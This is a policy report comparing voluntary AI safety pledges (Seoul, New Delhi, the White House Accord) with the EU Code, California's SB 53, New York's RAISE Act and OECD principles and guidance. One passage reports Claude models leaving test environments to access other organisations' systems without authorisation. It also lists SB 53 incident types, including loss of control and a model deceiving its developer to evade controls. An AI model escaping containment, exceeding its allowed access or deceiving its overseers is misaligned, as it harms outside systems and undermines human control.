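Published lists of the participants differ. The Asia Group, a consultancy, names seven international companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four Indian ones (Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket). Telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* leaves out Amazon and Cohere. All seven international companies had also signed in Seoul.

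Fortune (2026) reported that, under the commitment on usage, companies agreed to analyse how people use their AI systems and publish anonymised, aggregated findings. Governments could use these findings to study AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity. Figures by occupation and region could help a labour ministry decide where to offer training, but a chart of the most popular tasks would be of little use for identifying which occupations are changing.

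The other commitment is to strengthen the testing of AI systems across languages and cultural settings. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) welcomes it as a major step but warns that it could become a box-checking exercise. Existing tests are poor. Some languages with millions of speakers appear in only one set of tests, and many tests are translations from English.

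A translated test can miss questions that matter locally. Bhatia and colleagues give the example of health questions written for Western countries, where tuberculosis is much less common than in India. A model could pass the Hindi version and still give bad answers to the questions Indian patients ask. The researchers recommend involving local experts and cite a set of tests that Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project created with Indian community health workers. They also want companies to publish detailed results regularly and let independent researchers run their own tests.

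There is little public evidence so far that companies have fulfilled the pledge. Ten weeks after the summit, Bhatia and colleagues set out what companies should do but cited no results produced under the pledge. It may also be hard to tell whether new publications result from the pledge, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already releasing studies of how people used their chatbots before the summit. The White House commitments had raised the same problem, and Wang and colleagues had suggested that companies report after six months on what they had done for each promise and whether they had changed anything because of it.

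## From voluntary pledge to legal duty

California now requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, as companies promised to do in Seoul. New York will impose a similar duty from 1 January 2027, and in the EU developers can use a framework to show that they comply with the AI Act. These laws add requirements that the companies did not accept in Seoul, such as deadlines for reporting incidents. They also leave out much of the companies' strongest promise, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

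### Four versions of the obligation

As of early December 2026, the four texts compare as follows.

| | Seoul commitments | EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary, May 2024 | Voluntary way to meet binding duties, July 2025 | Law, in force since 1 January 2026 | Law, in force from 1 January 2027 |
| Who is covered | The 20 companies that signed | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same as California |
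| What they must write | Thresholds for intolerable risk, safeguards, and steps to take at a threshold | Measurable risk tiers, including one the model has not reached, and safeguards | Their approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards and internal use | A detailed account of how they test for catastrophic risks and reduce them |
| What they must publish | The framework, with exceptions | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk; the full text goes to the EU's AI Office | The framework, and a report with each new model | The framework; they also file disclosures |
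| Incident reporting | None | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, other limits for other harms | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Enforcer | None | European Commission, under the AI Act | State attorney general | Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

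In the two American states, whether a company has to comply depends on its size and computing power, not on whether it signed the Seoul commitments. A large company may have all the duties even if it never signed, and a start-up that did sign may earn too little to have the main ones. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the New York law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. Alibaba never signed, but it could have duties in New York if it trained a model above the computing threshold and offered it there.

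The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer could therefore have duties in the EU for a model that neither state's law covers.

The penalties differ even more. A company just above California's revenue threshold risks at most 0.2% of its annual revenue for each violation, and a much larger company such as Google risks a far smaller share. Under the statute, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish basic information about each new model, but the penalty clause mentions only large developers.

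### Copying what companies already do

California's SB 53 wrote company practice into law. The legislature found that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. It concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and standardised.

This finding is strong evidence that legislators copied the industry, but weaker evidence that they copied the Seoul text, which they did not mention. According to METR, companies began publishing frameworks in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. The summit probably influenced the law indirectly, by giving more companies a reason and a deadline to publish. Several of the ten subjects in SB 53 match clauses in the Seoul text, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and internal governance, but legislators could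 have found all of these in the companies' own documents.

New York then modelled its law on California's. Its legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that they amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the text with language from California's law, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports. Governor Gavin Newsom had called the California law a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

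Both states enacted weaker laws than their legislators first wanted. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the successor to a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Earlier proposals would also have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for some AI systems, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* calls the final RAISE Act narrower and less punitive than the June 2025 version.

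### Accepting a code as proof of compliance

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The instructions for writing a safety framework are in a separate Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts. The Commission confirmed in August 2025 that it considered the Code adequate.

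Article 55(2) links the two texts. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) explains that a provider may use the Code to demonstrate that it complies with the Act, while a provider that has not signed must demonstrate this by other means. Meta, for example, signed the Seoul commitments but announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. It has the same duties under Article 55 as its competitors, but it cannot rely on the Code to persuade the Commission that it complies.

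The Act provides some evidence that the drafters looked abroad. Under Article 56, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, must take "international approaches" into account when it helps to draw up codes. The Code is more exact than the Seoul text. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. According to Zhang and colleagues, signatories also estimate when their future models might pass the highest tier, which gives the authorities time to prepare.

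The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. It can also impose the fines in the table. Providers must bring models released before August 2025 into compliance by August 2027. The Code is not a statute, so a signatory that neglects its framework doesn't automatically break the law. But the signatory loses its best evidence of compliance, and the Commission can then act under Article 55.

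### Treating a false claim as a violation

A voluntary promise can also acquire legal force through what the company says about it. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer must not make such a statement about whether it follows its own framework. The ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

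Californian law can therefore apply to what developers say about the Seoul commitments, even though the commitments themselves remain unenforceable. Google DeepMind said publicly in 2025 that it was fulfilling them. If a developer made the same claim today, knowing that it had skipped a risk assessment it had promised, the attorney general could argue that it had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. The false claim might bring a penalty of up to $1 million, although breaking the commitment would still be lawful.

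Regulators could also try to enforce voluntary pledges under general consumer law. The US Federal Trade Commission has for years treated a company's breach of its own privacy policy as a deceptive practice, and it could try the same approach when a company breaches its own safety framework. It would have to show that the promise was likely to affect customers' choices, which is harder for a promise about safeguards against biological weapons than for one about the privacy of customers' own data.

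### What the laws add and what they miss

Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro missed no deadline in the Seoul text. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results by the day it deploys a new frontier model. The developer must also state how much outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't have to name them. A month's delay like Google's would now break the law if the model was above the computing threshold.

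The law is less effective against a company that rewrites its thresholds, as xAI did after it released Grok 4. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve the change or its justification. The attorney general could pursue breaches of the old version only if they happened while it was in force.

Some of the new duties concern conduct that outsiders cannot see. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The Act also protects whistleblowers, which the Seoul text does not. Frontier developers may not punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the Act to the attorney general.

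California's definition of an incident is much narrower than the recent problems at AI companies would suggest. In 2026, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had got onto the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Developers in California have to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

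- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The Act reserves the term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

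An intrusion that injures nobody and involves no deception fits none of these, so a company could lawfully not report it to the state. In the EU, the same event might count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories of the Code must report within five days. Zhang and colleagues think developers are more likely to report quickly under the Code because a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

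### Does any law forbid deployment above a threshold?

Neither state's law contains the Seoul promise not to deploy. SB 53 also uses "threshold" in a weaker sense. In the Seoul text, reproduced by AGORA, a threshold is the point at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless a company reduces them. In SB 53, a threshold helps a developer identify models whose capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Once a model crosses it, the developer applies safeguards and reviews whether they are adequate before deciding whether to deploy. The Act does not specify what the developer must decide if the safeguards are inadequate.

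Legislators in California and New York had considered banning the release of dangerous models. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. The June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act had a similar prohibition, but New York dropped it when it adopted California's approach.

California requires a large developer to "comply with" the framework it publishes, so a promise to stop is enforceable if the company has made one there. If a company writes that it will not release a model capable of helping a novice make a biological weapon until it has effective safeguards, and then releases one without them, the attorney general could sue. A company that wrote only that it "may consider" a delay would be much safer from a lawsuit. Stelling and colleagues found that this kind of wording is common in the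 frameworks and warn that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating one.

The duty to comply may therefore encourage companies to promise less. A lawyer who reviews a framework in 2026 has good reason to delete firm commitments that were harmless when nobody could enforce them. A large developer still has to describe its approach to all ten subjects, but it can do so without saying when it would stop.

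The EU Code comes closest to the Seoul promise. Under Measure 4.2, signatories go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, signatories must reduce them before going ahead and, where necessary, restrict, withdraw or hold back the model. Each company still sets its own criteria for what is acceptable. Unlike under the Seoul promise, however, the Commission can disagree with the company's judgement and take the model off the market.

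### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies made new voluntary promises. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI. All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments.

The signatories agreed on four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes. Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and so will an independent auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members will receive reports from the other three layers and ensure that the company fixes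 any problems.

The accord originally had no dates, but the companies accepted several after a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The target for the board committees is softer, as the companies "will aim" to have them meet by the same date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

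Anyone will be able to check in January whether the companies have hired auditors, but it will be harder to find out what the auditors do. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the four layers include no promise to publish what they find. The accord does go further than Californian law on one point, because the companies have voluntarily promised third-party audits, a requirement the legislature dropped before passing SB 53.

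Members of Congress have proposed binding rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet government safety standards. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal standards. An earlier version from July 2026 already included risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

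If Congress passed any of the three, a public authority could stop a release even if the company's own framework allowed it. That would be a bigger change than California or New York has made.

### Do pledges delay legislation?

Critics argue that voluntary pledges let a government appear to have acted. The White House Accord partly supports this argument. It followed a series of safety failures at AI companies, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as making industry self-regulation Washington's official response. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". David Sacks, a White House adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety. An administration that believes this has little reason to ask Congress for a law.

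Defenders of pledges reply that pledges give legislators wording that companies have already tried. A legislature that requires a safety framework can look at a dozen real ones, see which parts developers found workable, and answer the complaint that the duty is impossible to meet. California's finding on voluntary frameworks shows that this can happen, and Newsom signed SB 53 only sixteen months after the Seoul summit. The accord's signatories also acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn their measures into law, as Mascellino reports, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

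The evidence that voluntary pledges delayed legislation is weak. Within ten weeks of the accord, members of Congress proposed two new bills and revised a third, though none has passed. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 four months after the Seoul summit, but the bill had powerful opponents who would have fought it with or without a pledge. Nobody can observe what legislators would have done without the pledges.

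The claim that pledges weaken legislation is more persuasive. California and New York mostly require large developers to describe and follow their own rules, which many had already agreed to do. Without the pledges, a legislature might have started with the harm it wanted to prevent and set a limit itself. But pledges cannot be the whole explanation, because the companies had also promised in Seoul to hold back models they could not make safe. Legislators could have used that wording but left it out, so political resistance to a ban probably mattered more than a lack of tested wording.

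The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts both rely on independent organisations to verify companies' safety. Successful audits under the accord would therefore give Congress a model to copy, but they would also let opponents of the bills argue that no law is needed. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it immediately, companies' own arrangements would have to take the place of many of those measures until mid-2028.

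## Convergence: whether the agreements make national rules more alike

Japan, South Korea, Italy and the United States all accepted the OECD AI principles in 2019. In 2025, the first three each passed a national AI law, while the US federal government moved towards deregulation. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report* notes that governments acted on AI that year "but not in the same direction".

Convergence means that national rules become more alike over time, whatever the cause. To credit the OECD principles or the summits with it, one has to show four things:

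- Governments endorse a common text.
- Their officials use it when they draft national rules.
- They would not have reached the same rules without it.
- The resulting duties are alike enough to change what a firm must do.

The evidence gets weaker down the list.

The OECD Recommendation has 48 Adherents, and China and India have endorsed the G20's version of the principles. These endorsements may have brought governments closer together, but they may also reflect agreement that already existed. Many governments had helped develop the principles, including the British, as Ritchie and colleagues note. If officials put their own government's views into an international text and the same views later appear in national policy, the text may not have influenced that policy.

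### How governments have used the principles

By January 2024, 41 Adherents had a national AI strategy and three more were preparing one, according to the OECD's 2024 implementation report. Only a few countries had one in 2017. The report names several governments that drew on the principles:

- Korea used them in its national strategy, its ethical standards and its plan for trustworthy AI.
- Italy and Türkiye built them into their national strategies, and Lithuania included some of them.
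- Japan referred to them in the work of two government councils and in draft AI guidelines for business.
- Denmark and Ireland put them into guidelines for the public sector.
- Mexico used them in recommendations on personal data and AI.

The OECD also lists the British white paper on AI governance, which it says aligns directly with the principles. That is a weaker claim, because two texts can align without either having influenced the other.

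None of these documents is a statute. The clearest borrowing the OECD cites in binding texts is its definition of an AI system. The list of documents is also short, given that the OECD then had 46 Adherents to ask, and some of them gave no example of publicising the principles at home. A strategy can still shape later legislation. Korean officials had worked with the principles for several years before Korea passed its AI Basic Act, but this does not show which of the Act's duties came from the principles.

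The OECD also drew on other bodies' texts. Its 2024 report proposed naming privacy in the heading of principle 1.2, partly to match the EU's draft AI Act and a risk-management framework from NIST, the American standards agency. NIST had already used the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems. Because officials read one another's drafts, a similarity between two texts rarely shows who had the idea first.

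### Weaknesses in the OECD's evidence

Most of the OECD's information comes from officials in the governments it describes. They report their own policies to its database, and they answered a questionnaire for the 2024 report. Only seven of them answered a question about the risks of generative AI.

Most of the officials who replied to the OECD reported positive results. They know better than outsiders which documents they consulted, but officials responsible for AI policy have little reason to tell the OECD that its principles made no difference.

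By January 2024, Adherents and the EU had supplied 850 of the 1,020 initiatives in the database, or about 18 each, while the other jurisdictions had supplied about seven each. Adherence might lead governments to do more, but most Adherents are rich countries that have worked with the OECD for decades, so they may have more policies anyway and report them more diligently.

The OECD also counts measures that predate its 2019 Recommendation, so the principles cannot have caused them. Its examples of support for the transparency principle include Norway's 1967 Public Administration Act and a 2016 French law on the algorithms that public bodies use. Counting such laws is reasonable for checking whether a country's rules fit the principles, but the total is misleading if readers take it as a measure of the OECD's influence.

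Some Adherents attributed their difficulty in applying the principles to limited technical knowledge and resources, and to the principles' general wording. Two ministries can therefore consult the same principle in good faith and write quite different rules.

### The OECD.AI Index and the Policy Toolkit

The OECD's AI Index, published on 19 February 2026, combines 28 indicators into a composite measure with five components, one for each of the recommendations to governments. According to the OECD's *AI Index* page, it covers policies, institutions and other conditions relevant to the Recommendation. In its guide to the *AI Policy Toolkit*, the OECD gives investment levels and research output as examples of what the Index measures.

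In these descriptions, the OECD mentions no indicator of legal effect, such as whether a country's AI rules are binding, how often regulators enforce them, or whether people harmed by AI obtain a remedy. Two countries could therefore have similar scores and very different laws. The OECD says it does not intend the Index as a ranking or as an "absolute measure of implementation".

Two other features make the Index hard to use as a test of convergence. It covers only OECD members, so it cannot show whether Adherents' policies differ from those of other countries. The OECD also warns that indicators and data may change from one edition to the next, which makes it difficult to track convergence over time.

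*State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, comes closer to measuring the law. It scores countries out of ten for transparency and accountability, taking into account disclosure and licensing requirements, penalties and ways to seek redress. The scores are one author's judgement, so the reasons given for each country are more useful than the numbers.

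The OECD released the Policy Toolkit in June 2026 for a different purpose, to help officials find out what other governments have done. An official answers questions about one or more of six policy areas, such as data governance or education, and marks each policy "No/Don't know", "Planned", "In progress" or "Yes/Implemented". Each area takes 15 to 30 minutes. The Toolkit then lists gaps, and an AI search tool finds examples from a database that has grown to about 2,300 initiatives. A ministry might find that it has a strategy and an AI body but no formal oversight, and then look up how other countries set up their oversight.

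The Toolkit could encourage convergence, because officials who start from the same examples may write similar rules. But the OECD chose not to push governments towards one model. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, participants in workshops and interviews did not want the Toolkit to enforce compliance or rank countries against a single international standard. The questionnaire therefore follows how ministries divide their work, and governments' answers stay private. The OECD does not check whether the policies in its examples worked.

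The search tool also prioritises examples from the user's own UN regional group, so a Kenyan official will see other African policies first unless they change the setting. This makes sense because neighbours often have similar budgets and problems, but it may make rules more alike within regions than between them.

The interviews for the Toolkit also weaken some earlier evidence, because policymakers generally found it easy to map their national plans to the OECD principles. If most plans fit the principles so easily, a good fit is weak evidence that the principles influenced them. The OECD's launch article set a better test: within a year, it should be possible to point to concrete cases in which the Toolkit helped a country put the principles into practice. A ministry's drafts from before and after it used the Toolkit would be more convincing evidence than another count of initiatives.

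### The EU's market power

Many of the same rules might exist even if the OECD had never adopted its principles. The best-known alternative explanation is the Brussels effect, legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the way EU rules spread because the EU's market is so large.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes two ways EU rules spread abroad. In the de facto form, firms outside the EU voluntarily follow EU rules, often because selling one version of a product everywhere is cheaper than maintaining two. In the de jure form, other governments adopt rules like the EU's. A firm that already pays to comply with EU rules may lobby its own government to adopt similar ones, so that its domestic competitors have to pay too. Writing before the AI Act was final, the researchers expected parts of it to spread in both ways.

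There is some evidence of the de facto form. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies. Of those that cited the AI Act in their disclosures, 47% were headquartered outside the EU. The foundation called the effect visible and significant but "not yet broad-based".

The figure is a share of the companies that cite the Act, not of all companies, and a company can cite a law without following it. Firms based outside the EU must also obey the Act when they sell AI systems there, so an American company may mention it in its annual report only because of that duty. Better evidence of convergence would be that firms give customers outside the EU the protections the Act requires within it.

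The evidence for the de jure form is thinner. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, argues that the Act has inspired few imitations because it is complicated and expensive to follow, and because many governments expect more benefits than risks from AI. An article in Network Law Review also predicts that the EU's influence will be limited, but leaves the final answer to later empirical work. Korea's law is probably the most similar to the EU's among the major economies, since its "high-impact" category resembles the EU's "high-risk" one. Japan's legislature had the EU's example to follow but passed a law without penalties.

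The EU has also delayed part of the Act by 16 months. eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade, interprets the delay as a sign that regulators' capacity has not kept up with their ambitions. A government that wanted to copy the high-risk rules would have little enforcement experience to learn from.

The EU's influence is hard to separate from the OECD's. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* points out that the EU can get its policies into international agreements and technical standards, including the OECD principles, and that other countries may then adopt them. For example, the OECD and the EU each adapted their definition of an AI system to suit the other, so both could claim some credit for the result.

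*Brussels effect or experimentalism* (Crum, 2025) compares the Brussels effect with experimentalist governance, a theory in which the AI Act is one approach among several and governments learn from one another without any of them setting the standard. The theory fits the OECD's database and Toolkit quite well. It also predicts that rules will differ between countries, since governments that learn from a neighbour's experience may decide to do the opposite.

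### Domestic politics and copying between neighbours

The United Kingdom and the EU are a useful test because they had already chosen different approaches when they accepted the OECD principles. A House of Lords committee judged in April 2018 that existing regulation was sufficient, and the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, had argued a year earlier against overarching rules for machine learning. The EU's 2018 plans already included an "ethical and regulatory framework". After the OECD adopted the principles in May 2019, each carried on much as before. Ritchie and colleagues describe how leaving the EU then gave British ministers the freedom and a political reason to regulate differently.

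The two sides diverged even though they had agreed on the same principles. No evidence from either side's drafting suggests that the OECD principles changed a major decision about whether to legislate, though the two might have diverged more without a shared text.

In the United States, more than 28 states had passed AI legislation by the end of 2025. State legislators often copy one another. Illinois has followed California and New York with a law for frontier developers, and GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three laws as an apparently co-ordinated set with shared definitions, scope and core obligations. Illinois is the only state that also requires AI companies to have an independent third party audit their safety practices.

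The centre argues that, together, these laws bring American regulation closer to the EU's AI Act. This is persuasive for frontier developers, but not for employers and lenders, whose use of AI the EU Act also regulates and these three state laws do not. The OECD contributed little to this convergence, since the laws grew out of the industry's own safety frameworks. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* calls California's influence on AI rules the "New California Effect".

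Copying can also stop abruptly. Colorado's 2024 Act took an approach to high-risk AI systems that resembled the EU's. The state replaced it with a narrower law in 2026, though the OECD principles had not changed in between.

Technical standards can also make company practices more alike. If manufacturers in Japan and Germany follow the same ISO standard for managing AI, they may keep similar records even where only one of them is legally required to. A comparison of company practices might therefore show convergence that a comparison of statutes would not.

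### What comparative studies show

*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) tracks how often national AI strategies include particular approaches and principles. Research, collaboration and knowledge transfer have steadily become more common in these strategies, and explainability and reliability appeared notably more often after 2020. Countries differed much more over human values and inclusion, and over how far the public should take part in AI policy.

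The OECD's 2019 principles could have influenced the strategies that governments wrote after 2020. But if the principles had been the main cause of convergence, inclusive growth and human-centred values, the first two on the list, should have spread along with explainability. Governments seem to have adopted the principles that suited them, and technical reliability is easier to agree on than social inclusion.

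The OECD reached a more favourable conclusion in 2024, finding that most Adherents' strategies focused on inclusive growth, human-centred values and fairness. The two findings could both be true, since a government can praise inclusion in the introduction to its strategy but propose no programme to achieve it. The 2026 study also found that diversity and inclusion were less prominent in EU countries' national strategies than at EU level, even though these countries share a legislature and a court.

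China has not adhered to the OECD AI Principles but has similar principles of its own. *Countries Reporting the Most Initiatives to the OECD* lists Chinese documents including governance principles for "responsible AI" and a white paper on trustworthy AI. A Chinese expert committee issued the governance principles in June 2019, within weeks of the OECD's, and they also call for fairness, privacy and safety. According to AI Governance Handbook's *International Regulation*, China has legally required providers to label AI-generated content since 1 September 2025. India, which has not adhered either, introduced labelling duties for online platforms in February 2026.

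A government can adopt a rule that fits the OECD principles without having accepted them. The most likely reason countries have similar rules on fake images and voices is that convincing fakes caused similar trouble in many of them at about the same time. China and India are an imperfect comparison group for testing the OECD's influence, because both endorsed the G20 principles, which came from the OECD's. Almost every country with an AI policy has had some contact with these texts.

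Better evidence of influence comes from drafters who name their source, as the Council of Europe did for its treaty, or from distinctive wording. The phrase "real and virtual environment" in Korea's Act very likely comes from the OECD's 2019 definition or a text based on it. Both examples concern the definition of an AI system. The OECD has clearly influenced how legislators describe AI, but there is much less evidence that it has influenced what they require people to do with it.

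### Transparency in four legal systems

Jurisdictions that accept the same principle can still impose different binding duties. The EU, Korea, Japan and the United States all accept OECD principle 1.3, under which people should know when they are dealing with AI and should receive enough information to challenge an output that harms them.

| | Telling people they are dealing with AI | Explaining a decision | Maximum penalty for not disclosing AI |
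|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Required, unless it is obvious | Right to an explanation of many high-risk decisions | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Korea, as passed in 2025 | Advance notice for generative and high-impact AI | Operators of high-impact AI must plan how to explain results, as far as technically possible | 30 million won, about $20,000 |
| Japan | No specific duty in the AI Promotion Act | No specific duty in the AI Promotion Act | None under the Act |
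| United States | No general federal duty; California bans deceptive bots in sales and elections | No general federal duty; Colorado requires explanations from 2027 | Varies by state |

Suppose a retailer with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion builds a sales chatbot and presents it to customers as a human assistant. In the EU, the retailer could face a fine of up to €30 million. In Korea, the maximum fine for failing to tell customers that the assistant is AI would be less than a thousandth of that, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. The retailer would break California's law if it meant to mislead people to sell them something. In Japan, the AI Promotion Act contains no penalty, although the retailer might still break consumer law.

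The four governments agree that the customer should be informed, but they disagree about whether to make this a legal duty, who should have that duty, and how large the penalty for a breach should be.

For a simple notice, these differences may have little practical effect. The retailer could add one sentence to the chatbot's greeting in every country at almost no cost. Explanations are harder to provide. A bank that uses AI to reject loan applications needs staff who understand the system, records of the data it used, and someone to answer complaints. The bank has much less reason to provide all this where the law does not require it.

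Penalties only partly explain what firms do. In the EU, the size of the maximum fine will matter less if regulators seldom impose one. Japan's approach assumes that companies will follow guidance from ministries, and a company that depends on good relations with its regulator may do so without the threat of a fine. Where this guidance works, the likely reasons are domestic, such as the relationship between firms and ministries, so a foreign firm without that relationship may respond differently to the same text. The OECD also cites a binding Japanese law, the Digital Platform Transparency Act, which governs how designated platforms deal with business users.

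American duties could soon change again. The Trump administration's proposed framework for federal legislation would leave consumer protection and public procurement to the states but bar them from regulating AI model development, according to the University of Turku. State rules on chatbot disclosure might survive as consumer protection. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, which are the American rules most like the EU's, would be at much greater risk.

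## Due diligence under the OECD's 2026 guidance

A company that uses AI in several countries faces different laws in each, but it can use the same process everywhere to find and deal with harm. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), released at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, sets out such a process. The guidance is voluntary. All OECD members, 17 other governments and the EU back it, according to *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance*, a post on the organisation's AI website.

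### Joining two OECD standards

The guidance combines the OECD AI Principles with the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which governments adopted in 1976 as recommendations to companies. The Guidelines now cover many subjects, including human rights, employment, the environment, bribery and consumer protection. In 2023, governments added that companies should carry out due diligence on harm linked to science and technology. In 2024, the OECD Council added responsible business conduct to the accountability principle in the AI Principles. Neither text explained what a company should do about a particular AI system.

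The 2026 guidance takes its process from the Guidelines and uses the AI principles as the outcomes companies check against. For example, a retailer that uses AI to screen job applicants would ask whether rejected applicants learn enough to object, as principle 1.3 requires. If they do not, the retailer has found a risk, and it can use the rest of the process to reduce that risk and help anyone it has already harmed.

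Responsible business conduct is the OECD's term for contributing to economic, social and environmental progress while avoiding harm and dealing with any that occurs. An adverse impact is harm to people, the environment or society in an area the Guidelines cover. It is "actual" if it has already happened and "potential" if it might happen. The OECD also calls a potential impact a "risk", meaning possible harm to others, whereas companies often use the word for a possible loss to themselves. If a lender's model wrongly rejects some applicants, those rejections are an adverse impact even if the model makes the lender more money.

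Due diligence is a company's continuing process for finding, preventing, tracking, disclosing and remedying such harm. It is broader than the one-off checks, also called due diligence, that lawyers carry out before a merger.

### Who should carry it out

The OECD divides companies into three groups by what they do, and a company can belong to more than one.

Suppliers of inputs for building AI include firms that collect or label data, cloud and computing providers, chipmakers, and the banks and funds that finance AI. The OECD estimates that annual venture capital investment in AI grew from about $6.4 billion in 2012 to $147 billion in 2024. It considers early investors well placed to influence a company because they help shape its plans. An investor could ask a start-up how it assesses risks and, if other methods fail, vote against board members or sell its stake.

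Developers and operators design, build, test, release and run AI systems. This group can also include a company that modifies an existing model for its own purposes. A hospital that adapts a general-purpose model to summarise patient records may therefore have a developer's responsibilities as well as a user's.

Users can be in any industry. They should weigh the risks of AI against the other harm their business might do, so a clothing manufacturer that uses AI only to write product descriptions could reasonably spend more time on factory safety.

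The word "deploy" may confuse companies that also follow the EU's AI Act. The OECD uses it to mean making a system available for use, whereas a "deployer" under the Act is an organisation that uses one. A bank that buys a credit model is therefore a deployer under the Act but a user under the OECD's guidance.

### The six steps

Each step includes a long list of suggested actions. The table gives one for each, with the record a company would have afterwards.

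| Step | One suggested action | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Embed responsible conduct in policies and management | Make senior managers responsible for AI due diligence | A policy and a written list of roles |
| 2. Identify and assess harm | Complete a questionnaire on each new AI system and examine the riskier ones in depth | The answers and any full assessments |
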